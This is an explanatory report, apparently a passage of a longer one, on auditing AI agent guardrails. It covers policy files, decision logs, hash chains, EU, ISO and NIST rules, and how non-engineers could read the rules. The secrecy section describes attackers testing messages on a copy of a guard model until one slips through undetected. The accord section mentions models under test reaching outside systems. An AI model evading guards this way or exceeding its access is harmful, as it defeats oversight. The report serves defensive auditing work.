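For a Dogwood rule, the auditor also needs the earlier events of the session, which AgentCore deletes after 24 hours. A retailer that wants to replay approvals has to copy those events elsewhere before then. The auditor needs the exact order of events too, because two refunds sent together can get different decisions depending on which one the engine evaluated first. AgentCore's spans include the nanosecond timestamp that the evaluator used for ordering.

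An auditor can learn much less from replaying a guard model. The retailer can store the customer's message, the prompt, the model's name and the threshold, and run the check again. If the model blocks the message again, that is some evidence that the first verdict was typical. If it doesn't, the cause may be ordinary variation of the kind Jinno observed, or the provider may have replaced the model, in which case the auditor is testing a different guard. Running the message twenty times gives a better idea of how the current model behaves, but can't establish why the earlier one gave its answer.

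The guard's written explanation doesn't fill this gap, because a model can produce a reasonable explanation for a verdict it reached on other grounds. The explanation is still useful because a person can check it. If the guard wrote that a reply "contains a full card number", a person can look for the number. Finding it shows that the verdict was right, but doesn't show how the model reached it.

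An auditor can learn more by deleting the card rule from the policy and checking whether the verdict changes, as in the test from *LPG*.

### Was the rule right?

A successful replay shows only that the engine followed the policy file, not that the policy or the input was correct. If the programmer typed 5000 instead of 500 for the approval threshold, every replay will show that a $3,000 refund needed no approval. Similarly, customer 2290's account may have been under review because of a clerical error, and the log would contain that error.

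An auditor can still use the log to decide where to look. Suppose supervisors approved 198 of the 200 refunds that the software sent them last month. The limit may be too low, so supervisors are reviewing refunds that nobody would refuse. Or they may be clicking "approve" without reading. The retailer would have to talk to the supervisors to find out which is true.

For the topic rule, someone has to label a sample of logged messages. A company that logs only refusals can estimate how many honest customers it turned away but not how many violations it missed.

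### Can anyone change the log afterwards?

A programmer who has let a $5,000 refund through by mistake would have a motive to edit the entry. Many logs therefore link their entries with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. Writing H for the hash function, each fingerprint includes the previous one:

```
h1 = H(entry 1)
h2 = H(entry 2, h1)
h3 = H(entry 3, h2)
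```

If someone edits entry 2, h2 no longer matches it. They could recalculate h2, but that would change h3 and every later fingerprint.

A chain alone gives little protection against an administrator who controls the whole file, because the administrator can recalculate every fingerprint. The retailer has to send the latest fingerprint regularly to someone the administrator can't overrule, such as the outside auditor. If it does so every night, nobody can rewrite yesterday's entries unnoticed, though today's can still be changed until the next fingerprint is sent.

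A related arrangement, called a Merkle tree, combines fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one is left. In a log of a million entries, an auditor needs only about 20 fingerprints to verify that an entry belongs to the log. The retailer can therefore prove that the entry for one complaint is genuine without handing over its other customers' records.

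No such method shows that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded every decision. A chain of refusals can have no gaps even if seven refunds never reached the engine.

### When the log contains what the rule protects

When the card-number rule blocks a reply, a complete log entry includes the reply, and therefore the card number. Engineers, support staff and perhaps a monitoring company can then read in the log a number that the guardrail withheld from one customer.

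OPA can run a masking policy before it uploads an entry. The retailer could hide blocked replies like this:

```rego
package system.log

mask contains {
    "op": "upsert",
    "path": "/input/reply",
    "value": "**REDACTED**"
} if {
    input.input.reply
}
```

OPA also records in the entry which fields it replaced or erased, so an auditor can tell a masked reply from one that was never there. The masking covers the input, the result and any stored lookups, but not other parts of the entry, so this policy won't remove a customer's email address from a logged HTTP header.

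Masking logged text makes decisions harder to replay. Once the reply is gone, nobody can rerun the card check on it or judge whether the sixteen digits were really a parcel number. Masking hardly affects replay of the refund rule, since the engine needs only an amount, an action and an account status. It is a much bigger problem for guard models because they judge the text itself. A retailer might keep the full text of a small random sample for a few weeks, under tighter access, and keep only the verdicts for everything else.

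Replacing a card number with its hash looks like a neat compromise, but a plain hash is easy to reverse. Suppose someone knows the first six and last four digits of a sixteen-digit number, which often appear in ordinary records. Six digits remain:

```
possible values of six digits           1,000,000
left after the card's built-in checksum   100,000
```

A laptop can hash 100,000 numbers in well under a second and find the one that matches. A hash that also uses a secret key prevents this as long as the key is stored elsewhere.

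The retailer also has to decide how long to keep the entries. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, but disputes over refunds can start months after a purchase. Whatever period it chooses, the retailer should keep the matching policy versions at least as long, because a log entry that refers to revision `9c41e7a` is not much use if somebody has deleted that revision.

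Deleting an entry from the hash chain breaks the link to the next one. The usual solution is to chain only the fingerprints and store the contents separately, so that the retailer can delete a customer's data without breaking the chain. The retailer should compute each fingerprint with a random value and delete that value along with the data. Otherwise anyone could test guesses about the deleted data against the fingerprint, as with the card numbers.

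### The EU's logging duties

The EU's AI Act sets explicit logging rules only for systems it classifies as high-risk, and those rules don't apply yet. Article 12 requires such systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require companies that provide or use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

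The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, leaves the wording of those three articles alone and postpones them:

| High-risk systems | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Parts of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The retailer's agent probably falls outside both lists, since neither includes answering questions about orders or paying refunds. If the same company used an agent to sort job applications, the duties would cover that agent.

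If a system was on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. It's unclear whether a new policy file could count as a significant change. Lowering a limit from $500 to $300 seems unlikely to qualify, but a file that lets an agent reject applicants without a person's involvement might.

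For regulated products, the amendment also lets the European Commission limit several duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19, where other EU law on the product protects people at least as well. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify the cases. The amendment doesn't let it limit Article 26, so companies that use such products would still have to keep the logs.

The Act describes the purposes of logging more than the contents. The logs should help people recognise risks, follow how the system performs after release and monitor its operation. Article 12 lists a minimum set of entries only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. A company that used an agent to screen applicants could therefore meet the duty with logs that omit the policy version, and an auditor could not replay the decisions.

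For the AI systems it supervises, the European Commission's AI Office can demand more than routine logs. It may inspect a company's premises, copy its data and records, and require access to the system and explanations of it. It may also order the company to preserve documents and appoint outside auditors. A company that refuses to submit to an inspection may face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. These investigative powers are broad enough to cover policy files and individual decisions, but nothing obliges the AI Office to read a company's policy files routinely.

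### ISO and NIST

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and outside bodies certify organisations against it. Under one of its controls, an organisation decides when to keep event logs, and must keep them at least while a system is in use. An organisation can exclude a control if it justifies doing so. The standard doesn't prescribe the fields of a log or require auditors to replay decisions. A certificate on the retailer's website is therefore evidence that the retailer has a process for managing AI, but not that anyone has compared `amount < 500` with the staff handbook.

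The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary AI risk framework that recommends monitoring how systems behave in use. Its older catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is more specific, and is mandatory for federal agencies and adopted by many companies. It calls for a record of each logged event's type, time, place, source and outcome, and the identities involved. OPA's entry for the $120 refund contains all of these, provided that the retailer's software supplies the customer's identity. SP 800-53 doesn't list the policy version, which matters most for replay.

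NIST's companion guide for assessors comes closest to requiring the evidence described here. An assessor checking whether a system enforces its access rules can examine its configuration settings and audit records, and can test the enforcement mechanism directly. For the retailer, that would mean reading the Cedar or Rego file, looking at individual refusals and trying a forbidden refund. These steps are optional, so two assessors may do very different amounts of work under the same control. In August 2025 NIST proposed adapting the catalogue to AI, with separate sets of controls for single agents and for groups of agents.

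### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, executives from six companies and President Trump signed a two-page accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy the most advanced models. Each company runs internal controls on its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them again, and a committee of independent board members receives everyone's reports.

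The accord had no dates at first. The companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on some in early December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
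| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The companies must hire the auditors by a set date, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitments are voluntary and create no new regulation. Mascellino reports that Trump called the accord morally binding.

One of the planned controls resembles the guardrails in this report. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies are to ensure that "models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Several signatories had disclosed cases in which models under test reached outside systems. To test such a control properly, an auditor would need both the policy files and the individual records to compare the connections that models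 made with those the rules permitted. The announced terms let the companies and their auditors choose the method and don't require the findings to be published.

| Text | Whom it covers | Does it ask for policy files or single decisions to be examined? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | Officials may demand them, but no routine examination is required |
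| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that seek certification | Not specifically |
| NIST SP 800-53 and its assessment guide | US federal agencies, and companies that adopt it | Assessors may choose to examine settings and records |
| White House accord | Six AI companies | Not in the announced terms |

### What an outside audit could test

Trail of Bits and Doyensec tested Cedar and Rego on constructed cases, so their published results don't show whether any company's live agent refused the refunds it should have refused.

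It's unclear how many audits of live guardrail decisions exist, partly because companies seldom publish them. In a SOC 2 audit, which is common in the software industry, an accounting firm assesses a company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. Companies usually share the report only with customers and partners who agree to keep it confidential. A retailer could ask its AI vendor for such a report and check whether the auditor tested the guardrail's decisions or only confirmed that the guardrail was switched on.

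The size of the auditor's sample matters as well. Suppose an auditor reads 60 of the guard model's verdicts and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate were 5%, a sample that clean would still turn up about one time in twenty:

```
0.95^60 = 4.6%
```

So the auditor can be fairly confident that the guard is wrong less than 5% of the time, which could still mean nearly 2,500 mistakes in 50,000 messages. Auditors often use samples of this size because checking cases by hand takes time. They have little choice but to sample the guard model's decisions, but for the refund limit they can replay every logged decision and match every payment. If they only sample those decisions too, the retailer paying for the audit should ask why.

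## Why do people outside engineering rarely see these rules?

An outside auditor can ask for the policy file and the decision log. The retailer's own compliance officer and returns manager often can't open either, and its customers have no access at all. Nobody seems to have counted how many compliance officers have read their company's guardrail files, so the claim that they rarely do rests on how the tools work and on a few interview studies. With standard tools, the picture would be roughly this:

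| Group | The rule | The decision | The reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance and legal staff | The handbook wording | Reports, on request | Whatever the engineers explain |
| The returns manager | The handbook wording, which the manager may have written | The approval queue and complaints | Seldom more than the amount |
| Support staff and supervisors | Training notes | The cases that reach them | Seldom more than the amount |
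| Customers | The published returns policy | Their own result | Often a generic message |

### Compliance and legal staff

The rule the software applies is in a code repository or a cloud console, and the decisions go to a monitoring service such as CloudWatch. A compliance officer needs an account for each system and has to know which files matter.

The closest evidence on access predates AI agents. In *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (2009), Bauer, Cranor and colleagues interviewed 13 people who controlled access to buildings or computer files at two universities and three non-profit organisations. The people who decided what a policy should be typically didn't enter it into the system themselves, and had little or no ability to view the policy in force. Those who entered it could view it, but often didn't know why it existed or when it should change.

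Even people who could change the policy lost track of it. Eleven of the 13 worked with someone who had similar powers to change it, and one network administrator told Bauer and colleagues that his memory was the organisation's most complete documentation. The retailer divides the work in the same way, between a manager who sets the refund limit and a programmer who codes it. However, none of the five organisations was a for-profit company, and a swipe-card system is simpler than an AI agent.

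The timing of compliance work adds to the problem. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) draws on interviews with six German officials. Separate units handled matters such as data protection and security, and could veto a project. Project teams consulted these units about events such as a new project or a new feature, and oversight generally didn't continue after approval. Interviewees often called the relationship adversarial, and some had trimmed their projects before involving the units. At the retailer, a compliance officer might review the refund agent once, before launch, and not be told when a programmer later changes the limit from $500 to $300. The study's sample is small, and all six officials were recruited through a course that one of the researchers coordinated.

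Engineers may have little interest in making the rules visible. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) brought together the developers at a small AI startup to discuss 14 requirements from the EU's AI Act. The developers prioritized requirements that helped users or their own work, and saw those that served verification as box-ticking. They might well see a readable policy page for the compliance officer the same way. Jarvers was also the company's AI governance officer, which gave the study unusual access but made one of its authors a participant.

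It's also often unclear who should be reading the rules. The professional association ISACA polled more than 3,400 people who work in areas such as IT audit, security and privacy. It reports that 38% of their organisations had a formal AI policy in 2026, up from 28% a year earlier, and that 25% had no active policy. In the same poll, 20% said they didn't know how humans oversee AI decisions where they work. The respondents' jobs involve such controls, so lawyers and line managers probably know less.

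AdExchanger cites research by the privacy professionals' association IAPP in which 67% said the privacy function has the main responsibility for AI governance. BSI's *The rise of AI accountability* (2026) found limited evidence that organisations consistently have clear owners for AI. In BSI's 2025 survey of more than 850 business leaders, fewer than a quarter reported having an AI governance programme. BSI offers training in ISO/IEC 42001, so it benefits when companies worry about this. The published figures cover ownership and oversight in general, and don't show how many privacy staff or business leaders could open a policy file.

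### Managers who own the business process

The returns manager knows what the refund rule is for, but usually hands over a sentence and gets back a working agent. Governments that turn law into software work the same way. *Catala* (2021), which introduces a programming language for legislation, describes how lawyers at French agencies write a detailed specification in ordinary prose and programmers turn it into code, often without looking at the law itself. Staff at one large agency said in interviews that the specification was often ambiguous, so programmers spent hours on the phone with the lawyers. The lawyers then checked the result with test cases, but tight budgets limited the number and quality of those cases.

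If a programmer decides that an approval expires after thirty minutes, a shop manager may find out only when a customer complains.

The approval queue shows the manager only the requests that were held for review. If 200 of 10,000 refund requests go to a supervisor, the manager can see those 200 and judge whether the limit is too strict. Any refunds that should have been reviewed but weren't are among the 9,800 that the agent paid automatically, which nobody in the returns department sees.

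Moving people's desks may not help much. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), which combines industry interviews with a review of earlier research, reports that silos form mainly because people talk to those whose tasks connect with their own. A returns manager and a policy programmer share few tasks unless the company creates some, such as reviewing test cases together.

Managers who want to write rules themselves have had few tools to choose from. *PolicyPad* (2025) reports on a 15-week study, in partnership with OpenAI, of how experts in various fields draft policies for language models. The study concludes that few tools support this work, partly because it is so new.

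### Employees who use the system

Many employees don't know what the rules are, let alone how software applies them. Tech Brew's *Workers are using AI faster than their employers can make rules* (2025) describes a survey of 48,000 people by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne. Half of the US respondents had used AI at work without knowing whether it was allowed, and 44% said they had knowingly used it improperly.

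People who don't understand a rule tend to work around it. *Towards Human-Centered RegTech* (2025) draws on interviews with 24 knowledge workers who use language models. They worried about leaking data and improvised measures such as distorting what they typed into the model. Unclear responsibilities and a lack of organisational support limited how well these measures worked.

Workarounds can also mislead the people in charge. Suppose the retailer's support staff use an internal assistant that blocks messages containing a customer's address, and they learn to misspell the street name. The dashboard shows fewer blocks, which looks like an improvement, but the addresses still reach the model. *How users bypass access control*, a study of 118 people at a multinational company, starts from the concern that security decision-makers often can't see the problems access rules cause. Its participants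 reported their own behaviour, so they may have left out the worst examples.

### Customers

A customer sees whether the refund went through and whatever message the agent writes. NeMo's stock apology and AgentCore's default denial don't mention a business rule, so a customer who wants to appeal doesn't know which rule to challenge.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the way a chatbot refuses a request affects how people rate the refusal. In the experiment, 480 Americans rated a total of 3,840 chatbot responses. They rated flat refusals lowest and refusals with a reason somewhat higher, especially on how open the chatbot seemed. The best-rated kind of refusal was a vague answer that gave some general information without saying no. It had less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal.

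The retailer shouldn't copy the vague answers. A customer waiting for $620 needs to know whether the agent has refused the refund or sent it to a supervisor, and hiding this would probably cause more complaints later. The participants also played assigned roles and asked about topics like offensive jokes and privacy, with none of their own money at stake. The finding about reasons is more useful for refunds.

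### Which explanations rest on data

Microsoft's argument that companies scatter their rules over too many places rests on customers' reports. A survey of coding agents' instruction files by Zheng and colleagues, the developers of ActPlane, provides better evidence. They took the 1,127 policies that software could in principle check and asked whether the text alone contained enough information to check them. It did for only 26.4%. Another 64.2% depended on facts about the project, such as which command runs the tests, and 9.4% depended on the current task. Someone who read only the file would therefore have understood the intention of most rules, but not exactly what they required.

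The code is hard to review, even for people with a technical background. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) asked 41 people from software engineering and academic networks to act as security auditors and read access policies written in JSON for Amazon's cloud. In one task, a policy contained several narrow permissions and one that allowed everything, and 61% correctly listed what the policy allowed. In another, participants compared an old and a new version of a policy that looked different but allowed exactly the same requests. Only 44% saw that the new version added no access, and 39% saw that it removed none.

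No comparable experiment with compliance staff seems to exist for Rego or Cedar. *An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects* (Foalem, Khomh and colleagues, 2026), the largest study on that subject, covers 399 repositories and nine tools. It shows which tools programmers use and for what purposes, but not who reads the files.

| Explanation | Best support | Kind of evidence |
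|---|---|---|
| Files and consoles need special access | Bauer and colleagues | Interviews, from 2009 and not about AI |
| A rule's meaning depends on facts outside its text | Zheng and colleagues (ActPlane) | Data, from coding projects |
| Policy code is hard to review | Vatsa and colleagues | An experiment, mostly with technical people |
| Logs go to engineering tools | Product documentation | Clear about the tools, but the effect on readers is opinion |
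| Refusals carry generic messages | Product documentation | Clear for some defaults, but nobody has counted live systems |
| Nobody clearly owns the rules | ISACA, BSI and IAPP | Surveys, about AI governance in general |
| Companies hide rules to prevent evasion | Practitioners' reasoning | Opinion |

### Secrecy or disclosure?

Most of these causes are accidental, but a company may also have a good reason to keep a rule private, because people who know how a check works can prepare for it. An attacker who knows which guard model the retailer uses, along with its prompt and threshold, can test messages on a separate copy until one gets through. The retailer then receives only the version that works, so its log contains no failed attempts that might have raised an alarm. Publishing the signals that trigger a fraud review would help fraudsters in the same way. It's unclear how much fraud this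 kind of secrecy prevents.

The argument is much weaker for the $500 limit. Every supervisor knows the number, and a customer can work it out by noticing which refunds take longer. Publishing it would probably bring in some claims for $499, which the retailer could count. But the limit still works when everyone knows it, as long as it applies to the total refunded on an order. If customers can get around it with two refunds of $310, it needs fixing whether or not it's public.

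The best argument for disclosure is that outsiders find mistakes. In *Catala*, researchers wrote their own program for French family benefits and compared its results with those of the official online calculator. They found no differences, but the calculator didn't cover children in the care of social services. Because the source code behind the calculator was public, they could read it, and they found that it left out a legal exemption from an income cap for families with one child in overseas territories. The project corrected the error after they reported it.

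A retailer can't expect many customers to read its Rego files, and French benefits law was already public. But disclosure could still help ordinary customers. Someone who knows that large refunds need a supervisor's approval can ask for a supervisor, and can point out that a $300 refund shouldn't have needed approval.

A sensible middle course is to publish the rule and keep the detection method private:

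| Rule | What the retailer could publish | What it could keep private |
|---|---|---|
| Refund limit | The $500 figure, and that refunds on one order count together | Nothing important |
| Permitted topics | That the agent handles only orders and returns | The guard's prompt, model and threshold |
| Card numbers | That the agent never reveals them | The search patterns |
| Fraud review | That the shop may hold a refund, and how to appeal | The signals that trigger a review |

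Under this arrangement, customers can't check whether the hidden method fits the published rule. If a jailbreak check made for English wrongly blocks more messages in Spanish, customers can't tell that from a public sentence about "attempts to manipulate the agent". Someone other than the programmers therefore has to see the private column too. The company can keep the prompt off its website to guard against fraudsters and still give its own compliance officer read-only access.

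### Writing rules in plain language

When AWS introduced its policy service in December 2025, it said that writing policies in natural language would help compliance teams "set up, understand, and audit rules without writing custom code". AWS cited no study in the announcement, and no independent test with compliance staff seems to have appeared since. A compliance officer could plausibly produce a first draft this way, but that would not show that the same person could spot errors in the draft or audit last month's decisions.

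Other vendors make similar promises. Computer Weekly's *Virtue AI PolicyGuard stacks custom AI guardrails with compliance frameworks* describes a commercial product (unrelated to the research projects called PolicyGuard) that turns an uploaded PDF into enforceable rules without engineers' help. The article consists of the company's claims and an interview with its chief executive, who says that when two regulatory frameworks conflict, the product applies the most conservative rules by default. But it isn't obvious which rule is the conservative one if one law requires the retailer to keep a log for six months and another requires it to delete personal data it no longer needs.

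A company could also ask a language model to explain the finished code. Vatsa and colleagues tested this on 587 Amazon access policies, and the models' explanations were fluent and consistent. But when the researchers gave each reasoning model a policy and 20 requests, half of which the policy allowed, the models predicted the right decision only 59% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models probably do better, but a compliance officer who reads a clear explanation still can't tell whether it's accurate.

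### Reading the code directly

AWS and others hope that a readable enough language will let non-programmers check the rules themselves. Cutler and colleagues offered only their own judgement on whether Cedar is readable enough. *SoK* (2023), a review of tools for writing access policies, recommends testing such tools on people with standard usability questionnaires, but leaves that to future work.

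*Catala* again reports the most relevant experiment. In a two-hour video session, eighteen law students with no programming experience read a piece of US tax law alongside the code that implemented it. The researchers had planted an error by reversing a comparison from "at most" to "at least". After a question-and-answer session, seven students said they could certify that the code followed the law exactly, and two of those seven had spotted the error.

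The researchers found this very encouraging for beginners, and they suggest that the French students were less confident because they were unfamiliar with US tax law. For a company that wants a compliance officer's signature, the other five matter more, because they were ready to certify code that contained a serious mistake. The retailer's most likely error, writing `amount > 500` where the handbook requires `amount >= 500`, is even smaller than a reversed comparison.

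Some projects have experts work with engineers. *Eiger* (2022), a system for financial regulations, pairs the two instead of training the experts to write code, and the developers of *Catala* likewise had lawyers sit beside programmers. Governments have tried related approaches under the name "rules as code". According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), New Zealand's programme began in 2018, and the Australian state of New South Wales turned a gaming regulation into code in 2020, which its consumer agency used to build a compliance tool. The paper also notes that much of this work appears only on project pages and in conference talks, so it's hard to tell how well officials without programming skills understood the results.

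### Summaries, source links and better refusals

An accurate summary helps more than a readable language. Vatsa and colleagues built a tool that works out exactly which resources a policy allows, has a language model simplify the result, and then measures how closely the simplified version matches the exact one. If the match is too poor, the user gets the exact version. The 41 participants repeated their tasks with it:

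| Task | Correct with the raw policy | Correct with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| List everything the policy allows | 61% | 100% |
| See that the new version adds nothing | 44% | 95% |
| See that the new version removes nothing | 39% | 93% |

Everyone used the tool second, on policies they had already studied, so some of the gain came from practice. The researchers estimate that practice alone could have raised the last row to about 70%. A bigger obstacle for the retailer is that the summaries are a kind of code. Most lawyers can't follow a summary like `(mp3s/A1/.*mp3)|(lyrics/A1/.*txt)`, though an engineer can.

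Consoles, too, are usually designed for engineers. Virtue AI's dashboard, for instance, tracks violations along with API keys and response times. Schmitz and colleagues recommend designing oversight screens with the non-technical staff who will use them, using the terms those staff use at work. They base this advice on their interviews and haven't tested it.

Kholkar and Ahuja link each rule to its source sentence. Such links would let a human resources manager find that sentence without searching the file. Security engineers did the reviewing in their study, so it doesn't show whether other staff could use the links. The links also don't help reviewers notice a sentence that the software failed to extract.

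Refusals that name the rule have the most direct evidence behind them, though it comes mainly from software agents. ActPlane's developers note that when an operating system blocks an action, it returns an error such as `EPERM` ("operation not permitted"), which doesn't show which policy the agent broke or how to comply. Attaching a reason to each rule made their agent far more likely to correct itself. Given this result and the experiment on chatbot refusals, reasons would probably help people too.

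Under default deny, a request may be blocked without matching any specific rule, so the retailer has to write the explanation itself. For a $620 refund, it could tell the customer, "Refunds of $500 or more need a supervisor's approval. I've sent your request, and you'll hear from us by tomorrow." For an account under fraud review, it could write, "A member of staff needs to check this refund", include a way to appeal, and leave out the signals that caused the review.

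### One page for the refund rule

The retailer can combine the more promising remedies on a single page for its compliance officer. For the Rego version of the rule, the top of the page might read:

| Refund approval rule | |
|---|---|
| Handbook wording | Refunds of $500 or more need a supervisor's approval |
| Owner | The returns manager |
| Code | `input.amount < 500` and `not under_review` (revision `9c41e7a`) |
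| Applies to | The website agent and the telephone agent |
| Exceptions | Refunds that staff enter by hand; accounts under review get no automatic refund |
| Tests | All 3 passed on December 1; live test on both agents passed on December 2 |

Below that, the page shows what the software does in particular cases:

| Case | Decision |
|---|---|
| $499.99 | Pay |
| $500 | Send to a supervisor |
| $3,000 | Send to a supervisor |
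| $310 twice on one order | Pay both |
| £450 | Pay |
| $120, account under review | Refuse |
| $120, account status missing | Pay |

The last part covers the previous month, with invented figures here:

| November | Number |
|---|---|
| Refund requests | 9,000 |
| Paid automatically | 8,760 |
| Sent to a supervisor | 180 |
| of which approved | 171 |
| of which refused | 6 |
| of which still waiting | 3 |
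| Refused because of an account review | 60 |
| Payments with no matching decision | 4 |

With the table of cases, a compliance officer can see without reading Rego that the agent pays $310 twice on one order, or that a missing account status lets a refund through. The officer can then ask the returns manager whether that's intended. If the programmer had typed 5000 instead of 500, the third line would show "Pay".

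The policy engine should produce this table by running the cases each time the policy changes. If a language model or a busy employee described the code instead, the description could be wrong in the ways that Vatsa and colleagues found. Software can also fill in the revision, test results and monthly figures from the repository, test run, log and payment system. People then have to maintain only the wording, owner, exceptions and list of cases. The list needs the most care, because readers can't see a problem on the page if it occurs in a case that nobody included.

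The same page would suit the returns manager, who could add cases from recent complaints. A page for the topic rule would instead have to show the guard model's error rates and some of the messages it wrongly blocked or let through.

The retailer can easily test such a page by planting a mistake in it, as *Catala* did, and giving it to a few compliance officers who don't know about the mistake. If they approve a version in which the agent pays a $500 refund without asking anyone, the page needs more work.
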